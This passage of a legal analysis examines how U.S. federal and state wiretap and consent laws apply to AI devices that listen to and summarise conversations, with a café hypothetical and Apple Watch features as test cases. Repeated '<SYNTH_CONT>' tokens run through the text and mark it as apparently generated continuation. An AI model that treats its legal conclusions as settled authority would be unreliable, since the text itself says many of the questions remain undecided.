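The point about inadvertent interceptions matters more in a café than it did at the hospital. If Lindberg really had left the machine on by accident, nobody violated the federal Wiretap Act, even though Leurck knew he was reading a private conversation and used it against the speakers. Ana's best defense against the strangers is likewise that she never meant to capture their conversation. If a court accepts that, she could also read the summary, keep it and send it to friends without breaking the Act, because disclosure and use are offenses only after an unlawful interception, and reading the summary would not make the capture unlawful after the fact.

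California has closed this gap for telephone lines, where repeating an intercepted conversation can be illegal even if nobody recorded it. In *Tavernetti v. Superior Court* (1978), a telephone company lineman heard someone offer to sell amphetamine pills while he was testing a line. He recorded nothing, but after hearing a similar offer on a second occasion he told the police, who used his account to get a search warrant. The trial court found that he had tapped the line as part of his repair work, which the statute allows. The California Supreme Court held that his disclosure was illegal anyway, "regardless of the original legality of the interception", because telling others intrudes on the speakers a second time. Two justices dissented, warning that a person who innocently overheard someone planning a robbery could no longer lawfully do anything to prevent it.

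*Tavernetti* rests on section 631 of the Penal Code, which covers taps on telephone and telegraph lines. Section 632, which covers confidential communications, has no similar ban on passing on the contents, so the decision would not help the strangers in the café.

### Keeping derived evidence out of court

Section 2515 of the U.S. Code bars courts and other official bodies from receiving the contents of an unlawfully intercepted wire or oral communication, or "evidence derived therefrom". This covers more than the disclosure offense does. If Ana unlawfully captured the strangers discussing a fraud, neither the transcript nor the summary could be admitted as evidence. A court could also exclude testimony from a witness found only through the summary.

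For thirty years the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, recognized a "clean hands" exception for parties who took no part in an interception. It applied the exception in the case of Ashley Grayson, a social media influencer who offered two acquaintances money to kill people who had crossed her. The acquaintances secretly recorded her on a FaceTime call, partly because they hoped to use the video as leverage over a house. Grayson argued that they had recorded the call for the purpose of extortion, which would defeat one-party consent, and that section 2515 therefore kept the recording out of her trial. The court ruled that the recording's legality did not matter because the government had not made it.

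The Department of Justice then conceded in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) that section 2515 contains no such exception, but asked the justices to leave the conviction alone because the other evidence was overwhelming. In *Grayson v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and told the Sixth Circuit to reconsider in light of that concession. Justice Alito dissented because he thought any error was harmless. The order does not decide what section 2515 means, but it leaves the exception with little support. An innocent lawyer who received Ana's summary of the strangers' talk from a client should not expect to get it admitted.

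### Retelling and the second listener

*Flanagan*'s distinction between retelling a conversation and letting a second person hear it comes from an earlier California Supreme Court case, *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). Richard Ribas's ex-wife, who had come to regret their divorce settlement, called him from Joan Clark's place of business and asked Clark to listen on an extension. At an arbitration hearing, Clark testified from memory that she had heard Ribas admit to keeping his wife from getting a lawyer, and Ribas sued her.

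Clark listened to a husband's conversation with his wife but made no recording or transcript. The court still held that the husband had stated a claim under section 631, which covers anyone who tries "to learn the contents or meaning" of a communication without everyone's consent. The wife was free to repeat what her husband said, but Clark's listening took away the husband's control over who heard him firsthand.

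The court thought the legislature probably meant section 631 to stop people from evading the ban on tape recording, for example by asking a secretary to secretly transcribe a call over an extension. An ambient agent that writes up what it hears and keeps no audio does much the same thing as that secretary.

*Ribas* also separates capture from later use in deciding what money a plaintiff can seek. The only actual harm Ribas claimed came from Clark's testimony, and the law protects witnesses from suits over what they say in such proceedings. He could still seek the $3,000 that the statute then allowed for each violation, because his right to it arose as soon as Clark listened. By that logic, Carla would not have to show that Ana's summary harmed her.

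In *Gruber v. Yelp Inc.* (2020), the California Court of Appeal considered Yelp's practice of recording every outgoing sales call, usually capturing only its own employee's voice. Eric Gruber, a lawyer who ran a small firm, took a dozen or more of these calls. He talked about needing money for a bookkeeper and joked about beer with a salesman who was a friend. The trial judge ruled for Yelp because Yelp had not recorded Gruber's voice.

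The appeals court reversed. It read "communication" as a single exchange that belongs to everyone in it, so recording any part requires everyone's consent. Yelp's employees had also restated some of what Gruber told them, and their recorded side of the call showed their reactions as he spoke. The court did not decide whether Gruber could prove the rest of his case. A commentary in the Daily Journal (2020), a legal newspaper, argued that the court was wrong to apply the statute to one-sided recordings.

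If *Gruber* is right, a device that transcribed only Ana would still be legally risky in California. When Ana says "So you need the lease by Friday, because the landlord is threatening you?", her words reveal most of what Carla said. An AI summary is less like a voice recording than Yelp's tapes were, but it also shows how someone understood the other person, and the software produces it from the live conversation.

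### The verbs in state law

Outside the federal Act, much depends on the verb the legislature chose. The table quotes the operative words from six states that require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. The last column assumes that the wearer uses the device secretly and that the statute protects the conversation.

| State | Words in the statute | Device that outputs only a summary |
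|---|---|---|
| California, in person | "eavesdrop upon or record" with an "electronic amplifying or recording device" | Probably covered, though a maker would argue that its product is not a recording device |
| California, calls | "to learn the contents or meaning" | Covered if an outsider does the learning; a participant's own recording falls under other sections |
| Illinois | "overhearing, transmitting, or recording"; for a participant, only "transmitting or recording" | Covers the strangers; covers Carla if the device sends her speech to a server or if the summary counts as a recording |
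| Massachusetts | "secretly hear, secretly record" the contents | Probably covered, because a written summary is a record of contents |
| Montana | "records" with a hidden device that "reproduces a human conversation" | Doubtful; a transcript reproduces a conversation more clearly than a summary does |
| New Hampshire | "aural or other acquisition of, or the recording of, the contents" | Covered, on the same reasoning as the federal Act |
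| Washington | "intercept, or record" with a device "designed to record or transmit" | Stronger if the device streams audio to a server, arguable if everything stays on the device |

New Hampshire is the easiest case because its statute mentions acquisition as well as recording, and a device has to acquire speech before it can summarize it. The Massachusetts statute defines the contents of a conversation to include its substance and purport, so software that writes down the gist arguably records those contents.

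Illinois law prohibits people from overhearing a conversation only if they are not party to it. An agent that processed speech on the watch and kept only a list of tasks would therefore be easier to defend for Ana's conversation with Carla than for the strangers' conversation. The statute also uses the word "transcribes", but only in a clause about electronic communications to which the person is not a party. That clause could cover meeting software that someone leaves running on a call after dropping out of it.

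Montana's wording is the most favorable to device makers. A reader of the summary could not reconstruct who said what or in what order, so calling it a reproduction of the conversation would be a stretch. But a court might find that the device reproduces the conversation internally, as a transcript, before condensing it. No appeals court in these six states has decided whether a summary written by software counts as a recording.

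### Is a summary just a participant's notes?

A maker's best argument in an all-party state starts with what Ana may do without a machine. She can remember what Carla said or write it down while Carla is still talking, and if she knew shorthand, she could take down nearly every word. An AI summary contains less than those notes would, and nobody can replay it to hear Carla's voice. It would be strange for the law to allow the notes but forbid the summary.

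*Gruber* lends this some support. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and a group of media organizations had asked the court to make clear that journalists could take notes without everyone's consent. The court answered in a footnote that the California provisions apply to recordings made with electronic devices and "would not interfere with a journalist's right to take handwritten notes". It declined to address notes taken with a recording device because the case did not raise the question. The Reporters Committee later pointed out that the footnote also leaves out notes typed on a computer.

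But the footnote protects handwriting because no electronic device is doing the recording, and that reason does not apply to an AI summary. *Ribas* is worse for the argument, because the court thought the legislature meant to stop even the secretary on the extension, who only takes notes. When Ana writes on a napkin, Carla has one listener and knows who it is. The agent adds a second listener that takes in everything Carla says, including what Ana would have missed or thought too trivial to write down.

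The comparison hardly applies to the strangers. Ana did not hear them, so the summary of their conversation cannot be her notes. Cox's summary of the barista's chat with other customers had the same problem.

The notebook comparison works much better after the conversation. If Ana waits until Carla has left and then tells her phone "Carla wants the lease by Friday", she is repeating what she heard, and even California allows that. If she says the same sentence into the phone while Carla is still talking, she is closer to the Yelp salesmen, who recorded only themselves. A product that only took dictation from its owner would fit the comparison far better, but it would lose much of what people buy these devices for.

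### The café's transcript, summary, task and stored fact

Four of the products in the table hold some of what people said. The federal definition of contents gives a fairly clear answer for those at the top and a less certain one for those further down. The log entry raises a separate question, whether interception laws cover facts about a conversation.

| Product | Contents under the federal Act? | What no court has decided |
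|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | Little; the parties in *McCann* took it for granted |
| Summary | Almost certainly, since it states the gist | Whether a summary that gets the conversation wrong still counts |
| "Send Carla the lease by Friday" | Probably, since it shows what Carla asked for and when | Whether one short instruction is enough |
| "Dev has started chemotherapy" | Probably, if the agent also keeps a link to the conversation | Whether a fact stays contents once nothing shows where it came from |

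If the summary invents a quarrel between the strangers, the invented quarrel is not information about what they said, but the rest of the summary would still be contents, and the capture would be just as unlawful. A person falsely described would probably have a better claim in defamation.

The stored fact is the hardest to classify. "Dev has started chemotherapy" does not mention a conversation, and if Ana learned it from Dev, the note would have nothing to do with interception. The Act's disclosure offense depends on how someone obtained the information, so in a lawsuit the note's origin would matter more than its wording. Software that stores a fact without its source makes that origin difficult to prove, both for Ana and for anyone suing her.

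Sending a transcript, summary or extracted task to someone else is sometimes a new offense. If the agent emails Carla a reminder about the lease, it only repeats what she said, and nobody is worse off. If it sends Ben a summary that includes what Carla told Ana while he was at the counter, federal law doesn't prohibit that, because Ana's consent made the capture lawful. Illinois's stricter statute forbids using or disclosing "any information" that a person should know came from an unlawfully captured private conversation. If Ana had listened secretly to Carla in breach of that statute, passing on the note about Dev would be a further violation, whether or not the note counts as contents.

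The riskiest summary for Ana to forward is one of the strangers' conversation. If she captured it intentionally and unlawfully, each person she sends it to is a further disclosure, and she can hardly deny knowing how she got it. The First Amendment provides a narrow exception. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted call about a teachers' pay dispute, because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the interception. That exception would not cover Ana, because she intercepted the conversation herself and the strangers' holiday plans are not of public concern.

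The Act punishes someone who "intentionally discloses" contents. If Ana reads and approves a draft email, the disclosure is hers. But if she turned on automatic sharing months ago and the agent sends Ben the strangers' conversation while she is asleep, she chose the setting but not the message. No court has decided whether choosing the setting makes the disclosure intentional.

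## Where does the law draw the line between contents and metadata?

The federal Wiretap Act protects the contents of a conversation, meaning what people say, but not most facts about it, such as who took part, when it happened and how long it lasted. Lawyers call these facts metadata. Ana's log entry holds only metadata, so she could send it to Ben without disclosing contents. Other items in an agent's memory are harder to classify. A topic tag such as "health" looks like metadata, but the software has to read the conversation to produce it.

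### What Congress removed in 1986

The 1968 Act defined contents more broadly, to include "the identity of the parties to such communication or the existence" of the communication, as well as its substance. Congress struck out those words in 1986, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Under the old definition, a note that Ana and Carla had talked would have counted as contents even if it revealed nothing about the subject.

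The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), explained that the amended definition of "contents" separates the meaning of a communication from its existence and from "transactional records about it". The Justice Department adopts that explanation in *Definition—"Contents"*, a page of its manual for prosecutors.

The committee had pen registers in mind, which are devices that record the numbers dialed from a telephone line. The Supreme Court had already held that they did not violate the Act, partly because the 1968 text covered only what a person could overhear. But the 1986 bill also removed that limit. If identity and existence had stayed in the definition of contents, the law might have started treating pen registers as wiretaps. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that Congress thought such facts were harmless, because it may only have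 wanted police to be able to keep using pen registers.

The committee gave the example of police putting their own cameras in a meeting room, where capturing the picture is not an interception but capturing the sound is. So if Ana's glasses filmed Carla with the microphone off, the Act would not apply, though that might change if somebody ran lip-reading software on the video.

Some states never adopted Congress's narrower definition of contents. The Massachusetts wiretap statute, for example, still includes the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. A secret log of who spoke at Ana's table could therefore count as contents there, though it would be metadata under federal law.

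### From dialed numbers to web addresses

The leading case on dialed numbers is *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A man who had robbed a woman in Baltimore kept telephoning her. Police traced a car seen near her home to Michael Smith and, without a warrant, had the telephone company use a pen register to record the numbers dialed from his house. It recorded a call to the victim, which helped to convict him. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that callers know they give the numbers they dial to the telephone company, so they cannot expect those numbers to stay private. *Katz*, the telephone booth case, was different because the FBI had captured the conversation itself.

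Justice Stewart dissented because a list of the numbers a person calls could reveal the most intimate details of that person's life. The Court moved partway toward this view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it declined to extend *Smith* to a week or more of cell phone location records, so police now generally need a warrant for them. Both decisions apply only to the government. *Smith*'s reasoning also applies poorly to the café, because Smith gave his numbers to the company whose equipment recorded them, while Carla gave nothing to Ana's device.

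For private parties, the more important question is what the statute means by "contents". Ikuta (2014), in *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation*, answered it for the Ninth Circuit. When a Facebook user clicked on an advertisement or a game made by Zynga, the user's browser automatically sent a "referer header" containing the user's Facebook ID and the address of the page the user had been viewing. Users sued Facebook and Zynga, alleging that this information had reached advertisers and other outsiders.

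The court ruled against them. Using dictionary definitions of "substance", "purport" and "meaning", it concluded that contents are the message a person intends to convey, not "record information regarding the characteristics of the message" that arises as the message is sent. It compared a Facebook ID to a name and a page address to a street address, and a companion statute treats names and addresses as records. The words that Congress struck out in 1986 also supported this reading. The court cited earlier rulings that the time, length and origin of a telephone call are not contents, and one that treated a cell phone's location the same way.

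The users gave the example of a gay person, not yet out, who clicks an advertisement on a gay support group's page and so reveals to the advertiser which page it was. The court answered that nothing in the law equates contents with personally identifiable information, so a fact does not become contents because of how much it reveals or how much harm it could do.

The court accepted that a record may become contents when it is the subject of a communication, and it distinguished a First Circuit case, *In re Pharmatrak*, in which a company had acquired contents by intercepting forms on drug companies' websites where people had typed their names, addresses and medical conditions. The court added that a web address containing someone's search terms might also be contents, since the person had communicated those terms to the search engine.

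The Third Circuit's *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2015) took this idea further. The plaintiffs said that Google and other advertisers had evaded the cookie blocker in Apple's Safari browser and tracked which pages people visited. The trial judge thought that web addresses could never be contents. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the appeals court disagreed and adopted a functional test, under which the same kind of data can be contents or metadata depending on its function. For example, a telephone number is metadata when Ana dials it but contents when she reads it out to Ben.

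Google still won on the Wiretap Act because it was a party to the communications it had collected. Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Resurrects State Law Claims Against Google* describes how the court revived other claims under California's constitutional right to privacy and its tort law, which do not depend on the definition of contents. A bystander who could prove only that Ana's device logged metadata would probably also have to rely on such laws.

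### Pen-register laws

Congress gave metadata some protection. The 1986 legislation added a separate chapter on pen registers and on trap and trace devices, which identify where incoming communications come from. California passed its own version in 2015. Section 638.51 of the state's Penal Code forbids anyone to install or use either device without a court order, with exceptions for communications providers (Justia, 2024).

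The definition in section 638.50 covers a "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" but not contents. It does not mention telephones. Plaintiffs used it to bring thousands of suits against ordinary websites, arguing that tracking software that logs a visitor's internet address is a pen register. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), a federal judge let one of these suits go forward. By February 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), every federal judge in California who had addressed the question had read the definition to cover web trackers.

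State judges have been less receptive. In May 2026, a California trial court held in *Blaker v. NetScout Systems* that the law applies only to telephone communications, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Big Win for Companies Facing CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026). The law firm Finnegan notes that the judge also considered the statute's procedures for obtaining court orders, which an earlier federal decision did not address, and that *Blaker* does not bind other courts.

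In August, the California Court of Appeal took a middle position in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, a tentative ruling that it can still change. The court rejected the telephone-only reading because the legislature had copied a federal definition that already included the internet. But it read "pen register" to cover only metadata "likely to identify the destination of an outgoing communication". A visitor's internet address identifies the source, so the complaint against Variety's website failed as written, though the plaintiff could try to amend it.

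The legislature then removed most of the money at stake by passing Senate Bill 690, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30. The bill ends private suits under section 638.51 over conduct on websites, online applications and mobile applications. Rijo (2026) reports in *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* that it takes effect in 2027 and applies to pending cases. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that the conduct remains illegal and that the attorney general can still prosecute it. Plaintiffs can still sue over recordings of confidential communications or argue that a tracker collected contents. The bill therefore gives them a reason to argue that data they used to call metadata is really contents.

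The law on metadata covers telephone and internet traffic but not a log of who sat talking in a café. Under California's definition, a pen register takes information from "an instrument or facility" that transmits a wire or electronic communication. The strangers' voices in the café travel through the air, which the Senate committee treated as the mark of an oral communication, and their conversation involves no dialing or signal to route.

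If Ana's agent logs the number whenever she calls Carla, it records a destination, which even the *Variety* court would consider covered by the ban. But Ana has presumably agreed to this, and the court described the ban as applying when there is neither a court order nor the user's consent. If the agent runs as a phone app, Senate Bill 690 will probably prevent a private suit anyway.

### Sorting what an agent stores

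Memory systems attach many labels to a conversation so that they can find it again. One less familiar label is a text embedding, a long list of numbers that software computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When Ana asks what people told her about moving house, the agent can look for stored passages whose numbers are close to those of her question, even if nobody used the word "moving".

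No court has classified the labels in this table. The last column applies the 1986 definition and the reasoning in *Zynga* and *Google Cookie Placement*.

| Stored item | What the software needs to produce it | Contents under the federal Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place, duration | A clock, a location signal, a speech detector | No |
| Number of voices | The sound of the voices | Probably not |
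| Speaker label, such as "Speaker B" or "Carla" | The sound of a voice; for a name, also a match or a mention | Probably not, unless the name came from what somebody said |
| Topic tag, such as "health" | The words | Probably |
| Mood score, such as "tense" | Tone of voice, the words, or both | Uncertain |
| Text embedding | The words | Probably |
| "Ana knows Carla" | A history of meetings, or a remark | Depends on which |

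The first rows are close to the telephone cases. The count of voices is a little less certain than the duration, because a telephone company never had to analyze anyone's speech to learn how long a call lasted. Naming Carla as a speaker reveals a party's identity, which Congress removed from the definition of contents, although voiceprint laws may apply if the software recognized her by her voice.

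A topic tag is a very short summary. "Health" leaves out nearly everything that Ana's friends said about Dev, but the definition covers "any information" about the substance of a communication and sets no minimum amount. A maker could argue that one word for an hour of talk is too vague to be information about anything, which is plausible for a tag like "personal" but hard to argue for "chemotherapy".

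Whether the mood score counts as contents depends on what the court in *Zynga* meant by an intended message. Suppose Carla says "that's fine" in a tight voice and the software scores her as tense. If she was being sarcastic, her tone was part of what she wanted to convey, and the score describes her meaning. If she was trying to hide her annoyance, she didn't intend to convey the tension, and on the court's reading it might be a characteristic of the message, like its length. The score would be the same in both cases, so a court would have to ask Carla what she intended.

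An embedding represents the meaning of a text, and "meaning" is one of the three words in the statute. No person can read an embedding, but a program can sometimes recover the text from it. *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to reconstruct passages from their embeddings alone. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover, and an attacker needs access to the program that made the embeddings. Even so, a company that deletes Carla's transcript but keeps the embeddings has not clearly deleted what she said.

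The link "Ana knows Carla" can be either metadata or contents. If the agent inferred it from six log entries in which both voices appear, it is based on the speakers' identities and the existence of their conversations. If Carla mentioned that she and Ana shared an apartment in college, the link is based on what Carla said.

### Metadata made from words

The older cases do not fit AI memory neatly because an ambient agent often takes in the words of a conversation first and then makes something that looks like a record. A pen register never captured the conversation, and in *Zynga* the browser generated the header automatically, without anyone reading a message.

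Suppose Ana's database has two entries in the same format, "Carla, café, Tuesday 10:00" and "Carla, clinic, Thursday 12:00". The first logs a meeting that the device attended. The agent made the second after Carla told Ben about an appointment, but neither entry shows how it was made. Under *Zynga*'s account of *Pharmatrak*, the second entry is contents because Carla communicated the time and place.

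Where the metadata comes from matters most for the strangers. Suppose Ana buys an agent advertised as storing only metadata about people outside her own conversation. It writes "two voices, 40 minutes, real estate". The first two facts could come from software that measures sound without recognizing words. To write "real estate", the agent had to run speech recognition on a conversation when none of the participants had consented. If the other elements of interception are present, that capture is unlawful, however short the note.

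If Ana unlawfully captured the strangers' conversation and sends Ben only a note that reads "two voices, 40 minutes", she has probably not disclosed contents, though she is still liable for the capture. Section 2515's ban on derived evidence might keep even the duration out of court if the software worked it out from the strangers' transcript.

A maker who wants protection under the metadata cases would do best to use separate software that never recognizes words, and to log which program produced each entry.

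### How much metadata reveals

Stewart objected in *Smith* that metadata can expose a person's private life without revealing a word of conversation. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested this in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. An app that 823 volunteers installed on their Android phones gave the researchers records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages, but not what anyone said or wrote. Automated searches of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook identified the owners of about a third of a random sample of 30,000 numbers.

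Patterns of calls revealed more than single numbers did. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly with a medical laboratory and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another often called a gun dealer specializing in one type of semiautomatic rifle and spent a long time on a manufacturer's support line. The researchers used public sources to confirm that the first had a heart arrhythmia and the second owned that type of rifle.

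The participants volunteered, so they may not be typical, and these were a few striking cases from a large collection. The cases also relied mostly on telephone numbers, which Ana's log doesn't contain. But the log does contain places, which can identify a clinic as well as a telephone number can. If Ana drives Dev to treatment and leaves her device on, the log might show two voices at the same cancer center for four hours every second Tuesday. Ben could work out Dev's diagnosis from that, and under federal law Ana could send him the whole log without disclosing the contents of any conversation.

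## Does it matter if the device keeps no recording?

Deleting the audio limits what can happen to Carla's voice after the coffee, but it does much less to settle whether Ana needed Carla's agreement.

Two of Apple's listening features offer the best test of the difference, because Apple built them around the promise that no recording exists. It announced them on September 9, 2026, for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Live Rewind shows the wearer the text of what somebody nearby has just said. Siri Recap listens through the day and writes summaries of conversations. Both stay off until the wearer turns them on. Developers received them in a test version of the watch software on November 3, according to Snell's *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). By early December, Apple had not said when it would release them to everyone else.

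### Fifteen seconds, on request

While Live Rewind is on, the microphone feeds sound into a rolling buffer inside the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's chip that the operating system and apps cannot read. If Ana double-presses the Digital Crown, the knob on the side, the watch sends the last 15 seconds to a matching exclave in her iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech, deletes the sound and sends the text back. WIRED reports that if the phone is out of reach, the transfer fails and the watch still deletes the sound. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless Ana saves it or asks Siri about it.

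The double press also triggers a warning. The watch plays a chime, even on silent or with headphones connected, and fills its display with an animation and a microphone symbol. Apple says this is meant to alert people nearby. In Joseph Cox's tests the chime was quiet, and people in the middle of a conversation sometimes missed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). Cox also missed it in one café. Even a loud chime would come after the watch already had the words. Carla can be careful about what she says next, or ask Ana to let the snippet disappear.

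The double press gives bystanders more warning, and it also makes it harder for the wearer to claim that a capture was accidental. If Ana overhears something intriguing from the next table and presses the crown, she can hardly say that she never meant to capture the strangers' talk. The strangers' legal position may be weaker in that case, though, because if Ana could hear enough to get curious, perhaps they were not speaking quietly enough to expect privacy.

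### From the wrist to Apple's servers

Siri Recap starts with a small AI model on the watch that detects whether anyone is speaking but does not transcribe speech. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes this step from an 11-page privacy paper that Apple published with the announcement. When the model detects a conversation, the watch collects the sound in its Secure Exclave, encrypts it, sends it to the phone's exclave and deletes its own copy.

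The phone then transcribes the speech and shortens the text to less than half its length. Apple says this removes filler words, repetition and anything "suggestive of conversation tone", while keeping the topics. The phone deletes the audio, and another model screens the text for harmful terms.

The phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple runs for its AI features. It adds some context, such as what music or podcast is playing, calendar entries, the city, and labels like "home" or "grocery store", but not the exact location. A model on the servers writes a title and summary and sends them back.

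By Apple's account, what people say in the café passes through these forms:

| What exists | Where | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in the Live Rewind buffer | Watch | 15 seconds, unless Ana double-presses |
| Sound captured for Siri Recap | Watch, then phone | Until the phone has processed it |
| Full transcript for Siri Recap | Phone's exclave | Until the phone has condensed it |
| Condensed text | Phone, then Apple's servers | Until the servers return a summary |
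| Live Rewind snippet | Watch | About 30 seconds after the display dims |
| Siri Recap summary | Siri app | One, three or seven days, as Ana chooses |
| Anything Ana saves or exports | Siri app, Notes, Journal | Until she deletes it |

The table includes a transcript, although Apple says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript." Both can be true if "produce" means giving Ana something to read. But the phone still creates a full written version of what Carla said, which exists briefly.

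The servers are the weakest point. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) notes that they must decrypt the text to process it, which is less secure than keeping everything on the phone. Glenn Fleishman, who has followed Apple's security for nearly 30 years, was reassured by the design, partly because outside researchers can inspect it. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), he mentions that one of them found a flaw and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The servers are therefore not perfect, but outside inspection can find their flaws.

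### Apple's safeguards for people nearby

Apple does more for bystanders than most makers. Siri Recap does not identify speakers or even separate them into "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". It favors whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer, and it pauses while the wearer is listening to something through paired headphones or using their noise cancellation. Its filters are designed to remove financial data, government ID numbers, login details and some other personal identifiers.

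The rule against naming speakers protects Carla better than it protects Dev. A summary can include a name that somebody says aloud, and friends at a table rarely say their own names or each other's, but they do name people who aren't there. Ana's summary could easily describe a chat about a lease without naming the speakers, then report that Dev has started chemotherapy.

The filters probably would not help Dev either. Apple's examples of what they omit don't include health. The list may be incomplete, but testers have found health matters in their summaries. IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) includes the account of a CNN reporter who opened the Siri app and found a summary of a private talk with the reporter's husband. The summary had a key health detail wrong.

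Only Live Rewind plays the chime and shows the animation. Siri Recap gives other people no sound or visual cue. The watch notifies Ana when a schedule starts or stops Siri Recap, but it doesn't notify Carla. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, asks whether listening with no cue for people nearby is eavesdropping.

A promise not to record may lead to fewer warnings for bystanders. Smart glasses and recording pendants usually have a light, though people often miss it. CNN's reporter explains that Apple's watch has no light because Apple doesn't consider it to be recording. The reporter normally asks for consent before using a device like Bee, but found Siri Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. The reporter also left it on by accident and captured private conversations. This is one person's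 experience, but it is plausible, since everybody understands a request to record, while a request to let a watch condense a conversation takes a few minutes to explain.

### What testers found

Cox wore a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 with Siri Recap set to listen all day. It produced the café summary of strangers' chats, a summary of Cox's partner's therapy session that included specifics of what the partner talked about, and a summary of parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The partner said the therapy summary wasn't accurate.

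Apple says the feature uses signals such as "speech duration and intelligibility" to prioritize the wearer's own conversations over those of people passing by. Cox concluded from these results that Apple's statement doesn't match reality. When he asked Apple about it, the company repeated that the feature summarizes the conversations most audible to the wearer, and gave the example of a lecture in a quiet room, where Siri Recap summarizes the lecturer.

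According to Apple's reply, the feature prioritizes one conversation over another, but that excludes nothing when there is only one conversation to hear. Cox was typing, so the barista's talk with other customers was the clearest speech nearby, like the lecturer's. If the feature works this way, the strangers at the next table are fairly safe while Ana is chatting with Ben and Carla. They are most exposed when she sits alone in silence, which is also when she has the least claim to be remembering a conversation of her own.

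The call in another room is harder for Apple to explain, and legally it is worse than anything in the café. People can normally expect privacy at home, and a wearer who isn't on the call cannot consent to its capture. The wearer's only defense would be that the capture was unintentional. However, Cox tested beta software, and one weekend is too short to show how often it goes wrong.

### Leaving out the wearer's voice

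Apple could have reduced these captures by training the watch to recognize its owner's voice, roughly as the MIT team did, but it chose not to. Software that recognizes Ana's voice could drop any stretch of talk in which she never speaks. According to Tangermann, Victoria Song of The Verge traced the feature's worst recaps to Apple's choice, because without that training Siri "has a much harder time discerning when you're actually having a conversation."

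The choice also makes the feature's summaries less reliable. When a friend told the CNN reporter about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, Siri Recap listed the reporter as producing it. Another recap placed the reporter at music trivia instead of a karaoke party. Dialogue from television and video games appeared in the same format as real conversations. Accurate summaries were often too vague to use; one bullet point said only that someone had reassured others that there was enough food. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness.

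So a safeguard that avoids making voiceprints of anyone also makes it harder to leave the strangers out, and makes the result less useful to Ana. Calli Schroeder of EPIC told CNN it may be impossible to build an assistant that knows more about its owner and still preserves privacy. Apple's version suggests a slightly different problem, in which the assistant has too little information about its owner to tell whose conversation it has.

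### No recording, no violation?

Apple has not made a legal argument in public, but its support page suggests one. The page promises that there is "no recording to share, forward, or produce if requested by any party". People commonly call the state consent laws recording laws, so one could argue that if the watch makes no recording, Ana has done nothing that requires Carla's consent in any state.

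Critics first attacked the claim that nothing is recorded. Cox called it disingenuous, because Apple's own documents describe devices that take in audio and then delete it. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) accuses Apple of "slicing the baloney pretty thin". The critics have a point about ordinary language, since a chip that holds 15 seconds of sound has recorded it. But this is a weak objection to rely on, because digital hearing aids and telephones also hold sound for an instant while they process it, and a court could sensibly decide that such brief storage isn't what a legislature meant by recording.

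The better objection is that even if the watch keeps no recording, as Apple claims, the law may not be limited to recording. Lauren Weinstein, who runs the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, raised it on the day of the announcement. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature* (Weinstein, 2026), Weinstein observed that the word "legal" appears nowhere in Apple's privacy paper and that all-party consent laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording.

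The statutes mostly support Weinstein. Federal and New Hampshire law cover acquiring a conversation's contents, and California's covers eavesdropping, so in most places deleting the recording is no defense to a claim by the strangers.

Keeping no recording is a stronger defense where a statute depends on reproducing a conversation, as Montana's does. It can be weaker in a state like Washington, whose statute covers devices designed to "record or transmit". A plaintiff there could point out that the watch sends encrypted sound to the phone every time Siri Recap captures a conversation. It would be strange for that link to make the watch a wiretap, since Apple built it to prevent interception, but the wording allows the argument.

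A narrower version of the no-recording argument is sound, and the other two new watch features show why.

Sound Recognition detects sirens, alarms and doorbells, and Music Recognition identifies songs. The microphone also picks up the strangers' conversation, but Ana gets only an alert or a song title. Nobody learns what the strangers said, so a plaintiff would struggle to name any contents that she acquired. The same is true of the Live Rewind buffer if she never presses the crown. Siri Recap is different because it gives her the substance of the conversation, however long the phone keeps the audio.

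### What deletion achieves

Deletion matters a great deal for what might happen after the capture. Andrea Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, reviewed the privacy paper in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*. Fortuna concludes that if the design works as Apple describes, a subpoena, a jailbreak or a full copy of the phone's files would turn up no audio, only the text that the wearer kept. Nobody could play Carla's voice to her landlord, and Ana could not replay an argument to prove a point. Apple holds no keys to the summaries that sync through iCloud, so it could not hand those over.

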